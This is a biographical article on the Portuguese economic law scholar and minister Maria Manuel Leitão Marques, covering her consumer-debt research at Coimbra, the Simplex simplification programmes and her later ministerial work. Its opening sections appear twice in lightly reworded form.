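# Maria Manuel Leitão Marques: Coimbra professor, Portuguese minister and MEP

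## Economic law and consumer debt at Coimbra, 1975 to 2005

Maria Manuel Leitão Marques (born 1952) is a Portuguese economic law scholar and politician. From 2005 to 2011 she led Simplex, the Portuguese government's programmes to simplify laws and public services, serving from 2007 as Secretary of State for Administrative Modernisation. She was Minister of the Presidency and Administrative Modernisation from November 2015 to February 2019, and sat in the European Parliament as a Socialist from 2019 to 2024.

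Economic law is the law the state uses to organise and limit markets, including competition, regulation and consumer law. A Secretary of State in Portugal is a junior member of the government who works under a minister, so the post is much less senior than the one with the same title in the United States or Britain.

Leitão Marques's *Curriculum Vitae* dates both her law degree from the University of Coimbra and her first post there, as an assistant lecturer, to 1975. Although her degree was in law, the post was in the School of Economics, where she spent her whole academic career. She became a researcher at its Centre for Social Studies in 1979 and received a doctorate in economics, specializing in economic law, in 1990. She became an associate professor in 1992 and a full professor in 2003. The United Nations University (UNU) profile *Maria Manuel Leitão Marques* gives the same dates for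 the research post and full professorship. *Maria Manuel Leitão Marques*, from the Portuguese foundation Fundação Francisco Manuel dos Santos (FFMS), adds legal sociology and public administration to her fields.

### Competition and the courts

In 2003 she and the constitutional lawyer Vital Moreira published *A Mão Visível: Mercado e Regulação* ("The Visible Hand: Market and Regulation"). The visible hand is the state, in contrast to Adam Smith's invisible hand, his image for how people who pursue only their own gain can end up serving others through trade. Portugal set up its Competition Authority the same year, and its responsibilities overlapped with those of regulators of single industries. For example, a telephone company that shuts rivals out of its network may break both the general competition rules and the telecoms regulator's rules. Leitão Marques examined the relation between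 the two kinds of authority in two 2005 books, one she wrote with João Paulo Simões de Almeida and André Matos Forte and one she edited.

Her interest in business networks was older. Between 1992 and 1995 she directed a project on the legal forms of cooperation between firms, and in 2006 she published an essay on networks as "a challenge to the competition law" and another, with Ana Abrunhosa, on the gap between cooperation and concentration, the European term for a merger or takeover. A company that owns twenty shops may set one price for all of them, but twenty independent shopkeepers who agree on one price have formed a cartel. Firms in a network fit neither case well because they are separately owned but plan together for years. A strict reading of the rules could push small firms to merge when they would rather cooperate.

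Outside the university, she was president of the Observatório do Comércio, a commerce research office at the Ministry of Economics, from 1998 to 2002. From 2002 to 2005 she chaired the commission that monitored a code of good practice between Portuguese industry and the retail chains.

She co-coordinated a study of the court system in Portugal from 1991 to 1994, funded by the Ministry of Justice, and one in Mozambique from 1996 to 2000, funded by Portuguese and Danish aid. Her work on the Portuguese courts led her to consumer debt. Civil and commercial debt claims were a heavy burden on the civil courts, and many were already against individuals who had bought consumer goods. By 1992 she and her Coimbra colleague Catarina Frade were arguing that reducing this burden required preventing such disputes as well as processing them.

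### What the debt research found

From 1997 to 1999 Leitão Marques coordinated a project on consumer debt for the Instituto do Consumidor, the state's consumer agency. The fullest account of its results is *O endividamento dos consumidores em Portugal* ("Consumer indebtedness in Portugal"), a conference paper by Leitão Marques and Frade from October 2000. In much of it, they try to reassure people about debt. They thought that in public discussion people kept confusing debt with over-indebtedness, and treating a poor family with several loans as if it ran the same risk as a comfortable family with one mortgage.

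Over-indebtedness is a household's lasting inability to pay its debts as they fall due. It differs from default, which lenders usually declare after three missed instalments and which may be a choice, since some debtors can pay but decide that not paying suits them better. Leitão Marques and Frade also divide over-indebtedness by cause. It is active when the debtor helped to bring it about, for example by taking on loans without planning for them, and passive when illness, divorce or the loss of a job caused it. Advice before borrowing can help prevent the active kind but can do very little about the passive kind.

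Over-indebted people are harder to count than to define. Niemi-Kiesilainen, Ramsay and Whitford (2003), in their *Introduction* to a comparative volume on consumer bankruptcy, cite a study for the European Commission that classed 18 per cent of adults in the European Union as over-indebted because they reported difficulty in repaying. That figure must include many people who were worried about their debts but solvent. For Portugal, Leitão Marques and Frade had only indirect indicators, which they called very imperfect.

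The researchers did have good figures for debt itself, but they objected to how people read them. Household debt stood at about 80 per cent of yearly disposable income at the end of 1999, and commentators took this to mean that families paid 80 per cent of their earnings to the bank. The ratio compares everything a household owes, including a mortgage with fifteen years or more to run, with a single year's income. Whether a family can cope depends on the effort rate, the share of income that goes on interest and repayments in a given period. That was 21.5 per cent in 1998 and about two points higher in 1999. On those averages, a household with €10,000 a year to spend owed €8,000 and paid the bank roughly €2,350 a year, a burden but far less than the €8,000 a year that the commentators' reading implied. Averages can hide families in much worse trouble, so the researchers also looked beyond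 them.

Household debt had risen quickly from only 20 per cent of disposable income in 1990. Consumer credit came late to Portugal partly because the state had restricted it. Lobo's *O crédito ao consumo e o endividamento*, a paper for the same conference, describes official limits on credit from 1978 to January 1991 and ceilings on interest rates until September 1988. Once these controls had gone, real wage growth of around 3 per cent a year, falling interest rates and the spread of shopping centres all encouraged borrowing. So did a rental market that worked so badly that families bought homes instead.

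Yet few of them failed to pay. According to Bank of Portugal figures, about 4 per cent of loan contracts with individuals were in arrears and 1 per cent had reached litigation. Companies were filing a fast-growing number of debt claims against individuals, mostly for under 250,000 escudos (about €1,250), but the majority of these claims came from mobile phone, insurance and other service contracts. Leitão Marques and Frade still saw credit as a possible cause, because people stop paying for their home and car last. An unpaid phone bill may be the first visible sign that a family can barely afford its mortgage.

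The over-indebted people whose cases they examined tended to have low incomes and little schooling. The main triggers were unemployment and illness, sometimes combined with heavy borrowing and poor budgeting. All of these people had gone to an advice service, and the researchers suspected that many others were too resigned to ask for help. The cases therefore give some indication of who becomes over-indebted, but they can't be used to estimate how many people do.

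They viewed credit favourably. They rejected the old equation of credit with usury and the idea that consumer loans pay only for luxuries, pointing out that a washing machine or a car is part of a decent minimum. For a family in ordinary circumstances, credit did more to include than to exclude. But it widened access to goods without raising anyone's income, and lenders competing for market share ended up taking on marginal customers. So they thought lenders might fairly bear part of the cost of careless lending, and they listed possible duties, such as consulting credit databases before granting a loan. (The European Parliament dealt with the same subject during her term, when the EU revised its consumer credit directive.) They also stressed that the calm of the 1990s depended on rising wages and historically low interest rates. If rates rose, many families would probably be in difficulty.

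### A fresh start or a lesson

Some households will become insolvent however good prevention is, and the law must then deal with debts that nobody can collect. Leitão Marques and Frade compared two philosophies for doing so.

The American approach is the fresh start. It treats failed loans as a normal risk in a society that relies on credit, and gives consumers something like the limited liability of a company. Under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the debtor's non-exempt property is sold, the creditors share the proceeds, and most of the remaining debt is discharged. The debtor keeps future wages. Frade (2007), in *A regulação do sobreendividamento*, a doctoral thesis that Leitão Marques supervised, puts the time from petition to discharge at about four months. Leitão Marques and Frade attributed this leniency partly to the country's history of immigration, since many immigrants had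 left failures behind them, and partly to its thin welfare state, which leaves bankruptcy to provide some of the protection that public support would otherwise give.

Continental Europe mostly preferred what they called re-education. On this view, the debtor has overstepped, but may also be a victim of the system, and must earn relief by repaying all or part of the debt from present assets and future income under a plan. The parties usually try to reach a friendly settlement first. In France, the model case, local commissions with staff from the Bank of France have since 1989 examined each debtor's finances and drawn up a plan, and a judge intervenes only on appeal or to settle a disputed point of law.

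Many debtors cannot keep to a repayment plan because they have nothing to pay with. Leitão Marques and Frade cited French figures in which 35 per cent of the cases brought before the commissions involved debtors who could repay nothing. In the United States, Chapter 13 of the Bankruptcy Code offers a payment plan of three to five years, but Frade, drawing on American research, reports that debtors complete only about a third of these plans. This seems to me the strongest objection to the re-education model, since the people it suits worst, those without work or with very low wages, were the ones who appeared in the Portuguese cases.

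## Economic law and consumer debt at Coimbra, 1975 to 2005

Maria Manuel Leitão Marques (born 1952) is a Portuguese scholar of economic law and a politician. From 2005 to 2011 she led Simplex, the government's programmes to simplify laws and public services, serving from 2007 as Secretary of State for Administrative Modernisation. She was Minister of the Presidency and Administrative Modernisation from November 2015 to February 2019, and sat in the European Parliament as a Socialist from 2019 to 2024.

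Economic law is the law the state uses to organise and limit markets, including competition, regulation and consumer law. A Secretary of State in Portugal is a junior member of the government who works under a minister, and is much less senior than a Secretary of State in the United States or Britain.

Leitão Marques's *Curriculum Vitae* dates both her law degree from the University of Coimbra and her first post there, as an assistant lecturer in the School of Economics, to 1975. Although her degree was in law, she made her academic career in that school. She became a researcher at Coimbra's Centre for Social Studies in 1979 and received her doctorate in economics, with economic law as her field, in 1990. She became an associate professor in 1992 and a full professor in 2003. UNU's *Maria Manuel Leitão Marques*, a United Nations University profile, gives the same dates for the research post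 and the full professorship. FFMS's *Maria Manuel Leitão Marques*, from the Portuguese foundation Fundação Francisco Manuel dos Santos, adds legal sociology and public administration to her fields.

### Competition and the courts

In 2003 she and the constitutional lawyer Vital Moreira published *A Mão Visível: Mercado e Regulação* ("The Visible Hand: Market and Regulation"). The title refers to the hand of the state, reversing Adam Smith's "invisible hand", his image for how people who pursue only their own gain can end up serving others through trade. Portugal set up its Competition Authority the same year, and it had to share responsibility with the regulators of individual industries. A telephone company that shuts rivals out of its network, for example, may break both the general competition rules and the telecoms regulator's rules. Leitão Marques examined the relationship between the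 two kinds of authority in two books in 2005, one written with João Paulo Simões de Almeida and André Matos Forte and one that she edited.

Her interest in business networks was older. Between 1992 and 1995 she directed a project on the legal forms of cooperation between firms. In 2006 she published an essay on networks as a challenge to competition law and another, with Ana Abrunhosa, on the gap between cooperation and concentration, the European term for a merger or takeover. A company that owns twenty shops may set one price for all of them, but twenty independent shopkeepers who agree on one price have formed a cartel. Firms in a network are separately owned but plan together for years, so they fit neither case well. A strict reading of the rules could even push small firms to merge when they would rather cooperate.

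Outside the university, she was president of the Observatório do Comércio, a Ministry of Economics office that studied commerce, from 1998 to 2002. From 2002 to 2005 she chaired the commission that monitored a code of good practice between Portuguese industry and the retail chains.

Leitão Marques co-coordinated a study of Portugal's court system from 1991 to 1994, funded by the Ministry of Justice, and one of Mozambique's from 1996 to 2000, funded by Portuguese and Danish aid. The load on the Portuguese courts was also a reason for her to study consumer debt. In an October 2000 conference paper, *O endividamento dos consumidores em Portugal* ("Consumer indebtedness in Portugal"), she and Frade recalled a position they had held since 1992. They believed that debt claims weighed heavily on the civil courts, that many were already against individuals who had bought consumer goods, and that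 to reduce the load the state would have to prevent such disputes as well as process them.

### What the debt research found

Catarina Frade was a colleague of Leitão Marques at the School of Economics. Their paper came out of a project on consumer debt that Leitão Marques coordinated from 1997 to 1999 for the Instituto do Consumidor, the Portuguese consumer institute. In part of the paper, they tried to calm people down. They thought people discussing the subject in public kept confusing debt with over-indebtedness, and treated a poor family with several loans as if it ran the same risk as a comfortable family with one.

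Over-indebtedness is a household's lasting inability to pay its debts as they fall due. It differs from default, which lenders usually declare after three missed instalments and which may be a choice, since some debtors can pay but decide that not paying suits them better. Leitão Marques and Frade also divide over-indebtedness by cause. It is active when the debtor helped to bring it about, for example by taking on loans without planning for them, and passive when illness, divorce or job loss caused it. Advice before borrowing can prevent some active over-indebtedness but very little of the passive kind.

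Counting the over-indebted is harder than defining them. Niemi-Kiesilainen, Ramsay and Whitford (2003), in their *Introduction* to a comparative volume on consumer bankruptcy, cite a study for the European Commission that counted everyone who reported difficulty in repaying as over-indebted. The study put the share at 18 per cent of adults in the European Union, which must include many people who were worried but solvent. For Portugal, Leitão Marques and Frade had only indirect indicators, which they called very imperfect.

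They did have good figures for debt itself, but complained that people misread them. Household debt stood at about 80 per cent of yearly disposable income at the end of 1999. That ratio compares everything a household owes, including a mortgage with fifteen years or more to run, with a single year's income, but commentators took it to mean that families paid 80 per cent of their earnings to the bank. The effort rate, the share of income that goes on interest and repayments in a given period, is the measure of whether a family can cope. It was 21.5 per cent in 1998 and about two points higher in 1999. On those averages, a household with €10,000 a year to spend owed €8,000 and paid its lenders roughly €2,350 a year, though some families may have been in much worse trouble than the averages suggest.

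Household debt rose quickly from only 20 per cent of disposable income in 1990. Consumer credit had developed late in Portugal, partly because the state restricted it. Lobo, in *O crédito ao consumo e o endividamento*, a paper for the same conference, describes official limits on credit from 1978 to January 1991 and ceilings on interest rates until September 1988. During the 1990s real wages grew by around 3 per cent a year, interest rates fell and shopping centres spread. The poor state of the rental market gave families another reason to buy a home.

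Yet few borrowers failed to pay. Bank of Portugal figures showed that about 4 per cent of loan contracts with individuals were in arrears and 1 per cent had reached litigation. Companies were suing fast-growing numbers of individuals for debt, generally for less than 250,000 escudos (about €1,250), but most of these claims came from mobile phone, insurance and other service contracts. Leitão Marques and Frade did not rule out credit as a cause, because people stop paying for their home and car last. A family with an unpaid phone bill may therefore also have a mortgage it can barely afford.

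The over-indebted people whose cases they examined often had low incomes and little schooling. Unemployment and illness were the main triggers, sometimes on top of heavy borrowing and poor budgeting. The researchers suspected that many others were too resigned to ask anyone for help, so the cases give some idea of who gets into trouble but can't be used to estimate how many people do.

They viewed credit favourably. They rejected the old equation of credit with usury and the idea that consumer loans pay only for luxuries, since a washing machine or a car may be part of a decent minimum. They thought that, for families in ordinary circumstances, credit did more to include than to exclude. But it widened access to goods without raising anyone's income, and lenders competing for market share took on marginal customers. So they thought lenders might fairly bear part of the cost of careless lending,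 and they listed possible duties, such as consulting credit databases before granting a loan. (The EU revised its consumer credit directive during her term in the European Parliament.) They also stressed that the calm of the 1990s depended on rising wages and historically low interest rates, and that many families would probably be in difficulty if rates rose.

### A fresh start or a lesson

Some households will become insolvent however good the prevention is, and the law must then deal with debts that nobody can collect. Leitão Marques and Frade compared two philosophies for doing so.

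The American approach is the fresh start. Its premise is that failed loans are a normal risk in a society that relies on credit, and that consumers deserve something like a company's limited liability. Under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code, debtors give up their non-exempt property, the creditors share the proceeds, and most of the remaining debt is cancelled. Debtors keep their future wages. In *A regulação do sobreendividamento*, a doctoral thesis that Leitão Marques supervised, Frade (2007) puts the time from petition to discharge at about four months. Frade and Leitão Marques had earlier traced this leniency partly to the country's history of immigration, since many immigrants had left failures behind them, and partly to its thin welfare state, since people with little public support need another way to recover.

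Continental Europe mostly preferred what they called re-education. In this model, the debtor is at fault, though perhaps also a victim of the system, and must follow a plan to repay all or part of the debt from present assets and future income. Debtors and creditors nearly always try to reach a friendly settlement first. France, which legislated in 1989, is the usual contrast with the United States. Local commissions, with the Bank of France as their secretariat, examine each debtor's finances and draw up a plan, and a judge intervenes only on appeal or to settle a disputed point of law.

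Many debtors have nothing to pay into a repayment plan. Leitão Marques and Frade cited French figures according to which 35 per cent of the cases before the commissions involved no capacity to repay. The United States also has payment plans, under Chapter 13 of the Bankruptcy Code, and Frade reports from American research that debtors complete only about a third of them. These findings are a problem for the re-education model, which is least suited to people without work or with very low wages, who were common among the Portuguese cases.

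Another objection to any debt relief is that it rewards recklessness. Leitão Marques and Frade accepted that relief could make borrowers careless, attract opportunists and burden the courts with a new and complicated type of case. But they argued that it also benefits people other than the debtor. A collective procedure stops the quickest creditor from taking everything, and the state saves on welfare, housing and court costs. Lenders who risk losing money on a bad loan have reason to check more carefully before they lend, and Niemi-Kiesilainen and colleagues even count a generous discharge as a means of prevention. Nobody in this exchange had figures to show which effect is larger.

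### Proposals for Portugal

Portugal had no procedure designed for over-indebted consumers. *The fable of the grasshopper and the ant* (Frade, 2004) describes opposing proposals from two ministries. In 1999 the ministry in charge of consumer protection proposed a formal civil procedure in which the courts would have needed at least a year to reach a decision. In 2001 the Ministry of Justice proposed mediation instead. A network of public or private centres would advise debtors and help them negotiate with all their creditors, and the courts would step in only if the parties could not agree on a plan.

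"Searching for an Overindebtedness Regulatory System for Portugal and European Union", by Leitão Marques and Frade, appeared as a chapter in the comparative volume of 2003. The volume's editors describe it as a discussion of competing proposals for some kind of payment plan in Portugal. Frade also cites it on the mixed feelings behind the debate: the Portuguese were taking up credit that had become cheap and easy to get, but many still believed in saving before spending, and the same contradiction appeared in the response to every attempt at regulation.

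In their 2000 paper, Marques and her co-author leaned towards treating over-indebtedness as a social problem more than a judicial one, with independent mediators trying first and courts only afterwards. They reported this as the general view and gave no sign of dissent. They also wanted someone to monitor the figures, and on 19 July 2001 the Instituto do Consumidor and the Centre for Social Studies founded the Observatory of Consumers' Indebtedness, with both women among its researchers. On debt relief, they did not draft a law but set out eight questions that any legislator would have to answer, such as whether traders could apply as well as consumers, what should happen to a lender who had not checked the borrower's record, and whether a plan should end in forgiveness of the remaining debt. They warned against copying foreign regimes that did not suit Portugal. The lack of a finished scheme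 is understandable, since nobody had yet measured the problem.

Manuel Athaíde Ferreira of DECO, the largest Portuguese consumer association, called this way of working the only serious approach in a country where the classic temptation is to meet every difficulty by passing or repealing a law. He made the point in *O crédito ao consumo e o endividamento*, another paper from the conference.

A centre-right government replaced the Socialists, quietly dropped both proposals and put personal insolvency into a new Bankruptcy Code, in force from September 2004. It was not the law Frade had hoped for. Debtors could offer a payment plan, which needed the consent of a majority of creditors. Otherwise they lost their assets, handed over their disposable income for five years and could then apply for a discharge if their conduct had been exemplary. The philosophy was officially that of the fresh start,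 but the five-year wait made it a good deal closer to re-education. Frade objected mainly that everything went through the ordinary courts, which could hardly decide in under a year. She was committed to mediation, but she also had evidence. In its research in the courts, the Observatory had found few bankruptcies of individuals, and nearly all involved couples who had guaranteed the debts of a family business.

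By then household debt had reached 110 per cent of disposable income and unemployment was rising. From 2004 Leitão Marques supervised research on how unemployment affected indebted households, and Frade reported the first interviews that December. One group were factory workers whose plants had closed, most of them on less than €600 a month. Hardly any had defaulted. They had borrowed little and saved what they could, relatives helped with food and clothes, and some had given up buying medicines to pay the bank. Frade called them the ants. The second group, whom she called the grasshoppers, had gone to DECO or heard from debt collectors. Nearly all were from Lisbon, and they were better paid and better educated, with more loans and fewer relatives to help them. Frade warned against generalising from either group, and the comparison is biased because the second group consisted of people already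 in trouble. In her 2007 thesis she concluded that Portuguese families had kept over-indebtedness under control largely through sacrifices like those of the ants, and that people now in debt would have less to spare when later debtors needed help.

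## The Simplex programme, 2005 to 2011

Leitão Marques went from Coimbra into government in 2005 as head of the Unidade de Coordenação da Modernização Administrativa (UCMA), or Office of Public Services Reform. The unit belonged to the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, the department that serves Portugal's prime minister and cabinet. In May 2007 she became Secretary of State for Administrative Modernisation, and she held the post until June 2011, through two Socialist governments. Her curriculum vitae lists the same responsibilities for both jobs, so the promotion seems to have changed her rank more than her work.

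That work was mainly Simplex. *Better Regulation in Europe* (2010), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives Portugal's fairly low ranking in comparisons of national competitiveness as an important reason for the launch.

Simplex aimed to cut the administrative burden, meaning the time and money that people and firms spend on meeting the state's demands for information and permits, excluding anything they would do anyway. A shop would keep accounts even if no law required it, but Portuguese companies also had to report their accounts separately to four public bodies, and all of that extra work counted as burden. *The Simplification of Procedures in Portuguese Administrative Law* (Silveira, Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gives this example. Silveira had been a junior minister in the same governments as Leitão Marques, so the article is well informed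 but not detached.

### How a yearly programme worked

The first full programme came out in March 2006. Public bodies had sent in more than 600 suggestions, most without political approval, as the Presidência do Conselho de Ministros recalled two years later. The UCMA and the office of another Secretary of State struck out those that simplified nothing and narrowed the rest to 333 measures. *Simplex 2006* (2006) lists each measure with a number, a responsible ministry and a month for completion. Measure 112, for example, committed the Ministry of Justice to open a website for company certificates by December 2006. While a company's certificate was online, no public body could demand a paper one.

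The UCMA added a public consultation for the next programme, *Programa 2007* (2007), which had 235 measures. Anyone could comment on the draft measures or propose others, and the unit passed the suggestions to the ministries that could act on them. A year later the government put 176 draft measures to consultation and received 775 contributions, more than twice the previous number. About 54 per cent commented on the drafts and 38 per cent proposed something new. The final list of 189 measures incorporated more than sixty of the contributions.

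The UCMA undertook to report every three months on which measures were complete and to give reasons for any delay. A ministry that missed its date had to explain itself in public, and the method relied on that embarrassment and on the backing of the prime minister, José Sócrates. The UCMA both drew up the programme and checked its progress. In 2007 the government invited five outsiders to follow the work, among them a bank director, the president of Porto's chamber of commerce and the economist Teodora Cardoso. They took part as individuals and were chosen partly for their independence, but their role fell short of an audit because they were asked only to follow progress and help prepare the next programme.

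Simplex also covered new legislation, because the work of removing old formalities would never end if new laws kept adding more. Under the 2006 programme, drafters were to complete the Simplex Test, a multiple-choice questionnaire partly modelled on Belgium's Kafka test, for each new law. They had to establish whether the draft created new burdens and whether there was an alternative, and then estimate the cost to the people affected. They also had to check whether the procedure could be electronic and whether the new law could be merged with older ones. The government called the test a pilot project because Portugal did not usually assess laws in advance.

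Most of the 333 measures were modest. Of these, 101 eliminated certificates, often papers that people had to collect from one public office and hand to another. Another 108 replaced paper with electronic files, and 81 shortened procedures. Only seven counted as deregulation, the removal of unnecessary or excessive controls. The programme mostly kept the rules and tried to make them less burdensome, as one would expect from a co-author of *The Visible Hand*.

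### Three procedures before and after

The On the Spot Company (*Empresa na Hora*) procedure dates from 2005, a few months before the first Simplex programme. Until then, founders needed a notary's deed to set up a company and had to register it with the tax office and other authorities. Under the new procedure, they go to a single counter at a commercial registry office, where an officer registers the company without a notary and informs the other departments. Founders who accept a ready-made name and standard articles of association can set up a company in less than an hour.

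In *Making Life Easy for Citizens and Businesses in Portugal* (2008), the OECD compares that hour with the weeks or months that registration used to take. Silveira and colleagues note that the World Bank named Portugal "top reformer" for starting a business in its *Doing Business* report for 2007.

The hour covers only registration. Someone who wanted to open a restaurant still needed a licence, and might need further permits for tables on the pavement, an awning or a sign. Owners had to apply and wait for a decision before opening. Zero Licensing (*Licenciamento Zero*), which the government enacted as Decree-Law 48/2011 shortly before it left office, let restaurant owners send the authorities a notice instead. A joint procedure covered terraces, awnings and advertising. Inspectors could still visit later and act against a business that broke the rules.

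The programme had planned from the start, in Measure 179 of 2006, to replace prior licences for food shops and some other shops and services with a declaration. The owner would be responsible for following the rules, and officials would check after the business opened.

An owner who gives this kind of notice can start at once, whereas one who relies on tacit approval must wait for a deadline to pass before the authority's silence counts as consent. But the owner who gives notice never receives a decision, real or presumed, that the business is lawful. Zero Licensing therefore saved owners time but left them with more of the risk of having misread the rules.

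That may be why the simplified rules needed a legal commentary. In 2012 Leitão Marques, by then out of office, published an annotated edition of the Zero Licensing rules with Fernanda Paula Oliveira, Ana Cláudia Guedes and Mariana Maia Rafeiro. In a 2013 article, the same four asked whether new rules for industry amounted to a Zero Licensing regime for factories, and in 2014 they published a commentary on those rules.

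The Citizen Card (*Cartão de Cidadão*) affected far more people. Before it, a Portuguese adult carried separate cards from separate authorities, each with its own number. Leitão Marques writes that the new card replaced five of them. Silveira and colleagues list only four numbers on it, for civil identification, tax, social security and the health service. The fifth card was the voter's card. The Portuguese constitution forbids giving each citizen a single national number, so the Citizen Card carries the old numbers, and each authority still uses its own. People can renew it at hundreds of registry offices and in some cases online.

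### Measures completed and time saved

According to Leitão Marques's own curriculum vitae, ministries completed more than 850 measures from five central programmes between 2005 and 2011, and the three programmes for local government, launched between 2008 and 2011, produced more than 330. She puts the average completion rate at over 80 per cent of planned measures in both cases.

A completion rate is a weak indicator of time or money saved, because the measures differed so much in size. In 2006, measures 14 to 108 each removed the need for a criminal-record certificate in one situation, such as becoming a notary or applying for a hunting licence. Those 95 measures, which shared one responsible ministry and one due date, made up more than a quarter of the year's total. Yet ending yearly re-enrolment for pupils who stayed at the same school counted as a single measure, although it was meant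 to spare about 500,000 pupils and guardians a form. Ministries also helped to choose the measures by which the public would judge them, and they could complete a measure by opening an online service that hardly anybody used.

The 2006 programme's forecasts of benefits were uneven. The government expected companies to save up to about €22 million once they no longer had to keep certain account books. That figure could be checked, because it was the €14 registry fee multiplied by the number of existing and expected companies. The government also expected a single electronic system to cut delays to goods in ports from three or four days to one or two hours. The expected effects of a website bringing together job offers and training included reversing the rise in unemployment, which then stood at 8 per cent.

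The Standard Cost Model offered a more consistent method. An analyst multiplies the hours a formality takes by the hourly cost of labour, the number of firms affected and the number of times a year they must comply. If 10,000 firms each spend three hours a year on a form, at €20 an hour, the burden is €600,000. An online form that takes one hour would reduce it to €200,000. The inputs are usually expert estimates, so the model is better for comparing a procedure before and after a reform than for calculating an exact total.

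In March 2007 the European Union's heads of government agreed to cut administrative burdens on business by 25 per cent by 2012. Portugal adopted the same percentage but, according to *Manual PT SCM*, applied it only to rules of national origin and to the main events in a company's life. Leitão Marques coordinated a pilot that tried the Standard Cost Model (SCM) on a group of Simplex measures for such events, to see whether it suited Portuguese conditions. *SCM como metodologia de avaliação da prestação de serviço público* (Figueiredo, 2009) reports that Simplex was already using the model for its business measures by November 2009. Leitão Marques's curriculum vitae gives no figure for the savings, and the 2012 deadline fell after she had left office.

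Even a complete set of figures would have left out the cost of waiting, which the basic calculation does not include. It counts the three hours a restaurant owner spends on an application but not the rent on premises that then stand empty for four months. It would therefore understate the benefit of Zero Licensing, whose main attraction was that owners could open sooner. It would also leave out any harm that inspectors might have prevented by checking the kitchen before the restaurant opened.

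In a second pilot, Leitão Marques's office worked with the statistics institute of the New University of Lisbon on a system for measuring user satisfaction. It was based on the European Customer Satisfaction Index, which turns survey answers about users' expectations and experience into a score, and was meant to provide regular, independent evaluations of public services. Here too she describes the design but gives no scores.

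The OECD's review of December 2008 is the most substantial outside assessment from the period. It was the organisation's first study to examine administrative simplification and electronic government together in one country. The OECD called the Simplex programmes unique among its members, and praised the government for using technology to change procedures as well as to put them online. But Portugal had asked for the review, it appeared less than three years after the first programme, and its clearest result was that a company could be registered in an hour. The OECD also observed that only a limited number of its members had working systems for tracking the performance of such reforms, so weak evidence of results was a common problem.

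In a later paper for a research office of Portugal's Economy Ministry, Tavares still described the effectiveness of Simplex as understudied. He chose a qualitative study of the social security system partly because there was so little information about the programme's impact.

### Objections, and the election of January 2011

Leitão Marques knew that hundreds of small changes could seem unconnected. Her 2008 programme described the early measures this way and argued that people would credit the effort only when the measures formed a whole. To connect them, she organised services around events in people's lives. The 2007 programme, for instance, included a "lost my wallet" counter, where people could report a theft and replace several documents in one visit. She also defended small reforms in their own right, calling them "minor major reforms" in the title of a 2005 article and titling a 2013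 chapter on Simplex "A Quiet Revolution".

A more serious objection to replacing permission with inspection is that a bad kitchen or a blocked fire exit may hurt somebody before an inspector arrives. The government replied in 2006 that controls should match the risk. It proposed to drop prior licences only for the least dangerous class of industrial sites, which it expected to affect about 400 licensing decisions. The principle is reasonable, but it works only if inspectors visit, and completion rates don't show whether they did.

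Slow licensing also outlived the programme. Measure 331 of 2006 was meant to simplify municipal licences for building works. In September 2025 the minister for state reform, Gonçalo Matias, said nobody could tell how long it would take to license a construction project (The Portugal News, 2025). He promised to replace licences with notices "in many cases", and to trust people first and hold them to account afterwards. In 2026 the government was preparing a new business licensing code with fewer prior inspections, according to ECO News' *Portugal plans overhaul of business licensing rules*. Matias was promoting his own reform and had reason to stress the delays. Leitão Marques ran Simplex again as a minister from 2015 to 2019, but others were in charge of simplification for most of the fourteen years after 2011. Matias's promise is close to the principle of Zero Licensing, which suggests that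 the idea lasted better than its application.

The most awkward episode for the Citizen Card came at the presidential election of 23 January 2011. Voters had to give a registration number at the polling table. International IDEA's *Is technology used for identifying voters at polling stations* quotes this rule from the law on parliamentary elections. The number was on the old voter's card but not on the Citizen Card that replaced it.

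Registration had also changed. Under *Lei 47/2008* (2008), the state automatically enrolled every citizen over 17 who lived in Portugal, using data from the Citizen Card's shared platform. Cardholders who had given a new address could end up on another parish's list, with a different voter number and polling place. The law made voters responsible for checking their registration, but many had not done so. On election day, the online and text-message services for looking up the number were overloaded, and some people went home without voting.

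The Ministry of Internal Administration, not Leitão Marques's office, was responsible for the register, through its Directorate-General of Internal Administration. That is a fair defence of her on the failure of the look-up services, but an incomplete one, because her office had coordinated the card. The government had removed the number from the documents people carried while polling staff still had to ask for it, and Simplex existed largely to catch such mismatches between one department's reform and another's procedure.

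Turnout in the 2011 presidential election can't show how many votes were lost. It was 46.63 per cent, the lowest since Portugal's return to democracy in 1974, and Fondation Robert Schuman's *Presidential Election in Portugal* (2011) links the low figure to worries about unemployment and austerity, and to a contest in which little seemed to be at stake.

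## Minister of the Presidency and Administrative Modernisation, 2015 to 2019

After the Socialists lost office in June 2011, Leitão Marques returned to Coimbra and began advising others on the kind of reform she had been running. In 2013 and 2014 she sat on the European Commission's High Level Group on Administrative Burdens, which, according to UNU, advised on cutting red tape for companies, especially small and medium-sized ones. She also lists an evaluation of Mozambique's one-stop shops for the German development agency GIZ and two consultancies for Brazil, one of which included a study of how European governments measure satisfaction with public services. In 2015 she and Mafalda Domingues published an assessment of the public-sector reforms in Portugal's 2011 bailout agreement with the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund. That October she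 won a seat in parliament for Viseu, and on 26 November she joined António Costa's government.

The "Presidency" in her new title was the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, the department she had worked in before, not the office of the president of Portugal. She coordinated the Council of Ministers, which is the cabinet, and the government's lawmaking procedure. She was responsible for state reform, including Simplex, and her curriculum vitae also lists gender equality and the integration of migrants. Portuguese governments can legislate on many subjects by decree, without a vote in parliament, so the minister who coordinates cabinet business sees many new rules before they take effect. She was therefore much better placed than a Secretary of State to stop a new formality at the draft stage.

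Leitão Marques's old job went to Graça Fonseca. Under the Portuguese Government's *Programa SIMPLEX+ 2016* (2016), Fonseca designed, managed and monitored the relaunched Simplex while Leitão Marques coordinated it overall, so both share the credit and blame for what follows.

### Simplex+, from 2016

The first Simplex began with suggestions from public bodies, and the public later commented on drafts. For Simplex+, the organisers consulted the public first. Over four months they travelled 10,000 kilometres around the country, including the Azores and Madeira, heard 2,000 people and collected 1,400 contributions before settling the list. They also ran a competition, Startup Simplex, in which 196 entrants proposed ways to simplify public services. Three winning proposals went into the programme. One was a system to link farmers' cattle-tracking software directly to the national animal register,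 and its inventors expected it to save up to €36 per animal a year.

Each entry in the programme included the problem it was meant to solve and the source of the idea, so readers could check how much the consultation had shaped the programme. This had been difficult with the earlier lists. For example, the idea of early voting away from home came from the national tour, and the government planned to try it in the 2016 Azores regional election. The ministries' own representatives proposed sending new laws to the official printer electronically.

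The government announced 255 measures on 19 May 2016, Marujo (2016) reported that morning in *Trabalhadores dependentes vão deixar de entregar IRS*. The best-known measure, automatic income tax returns for employees and pensioners, gave the article its headline. Another would combine eleven sets of environmental licensing rules into one application, one permit and one fee.

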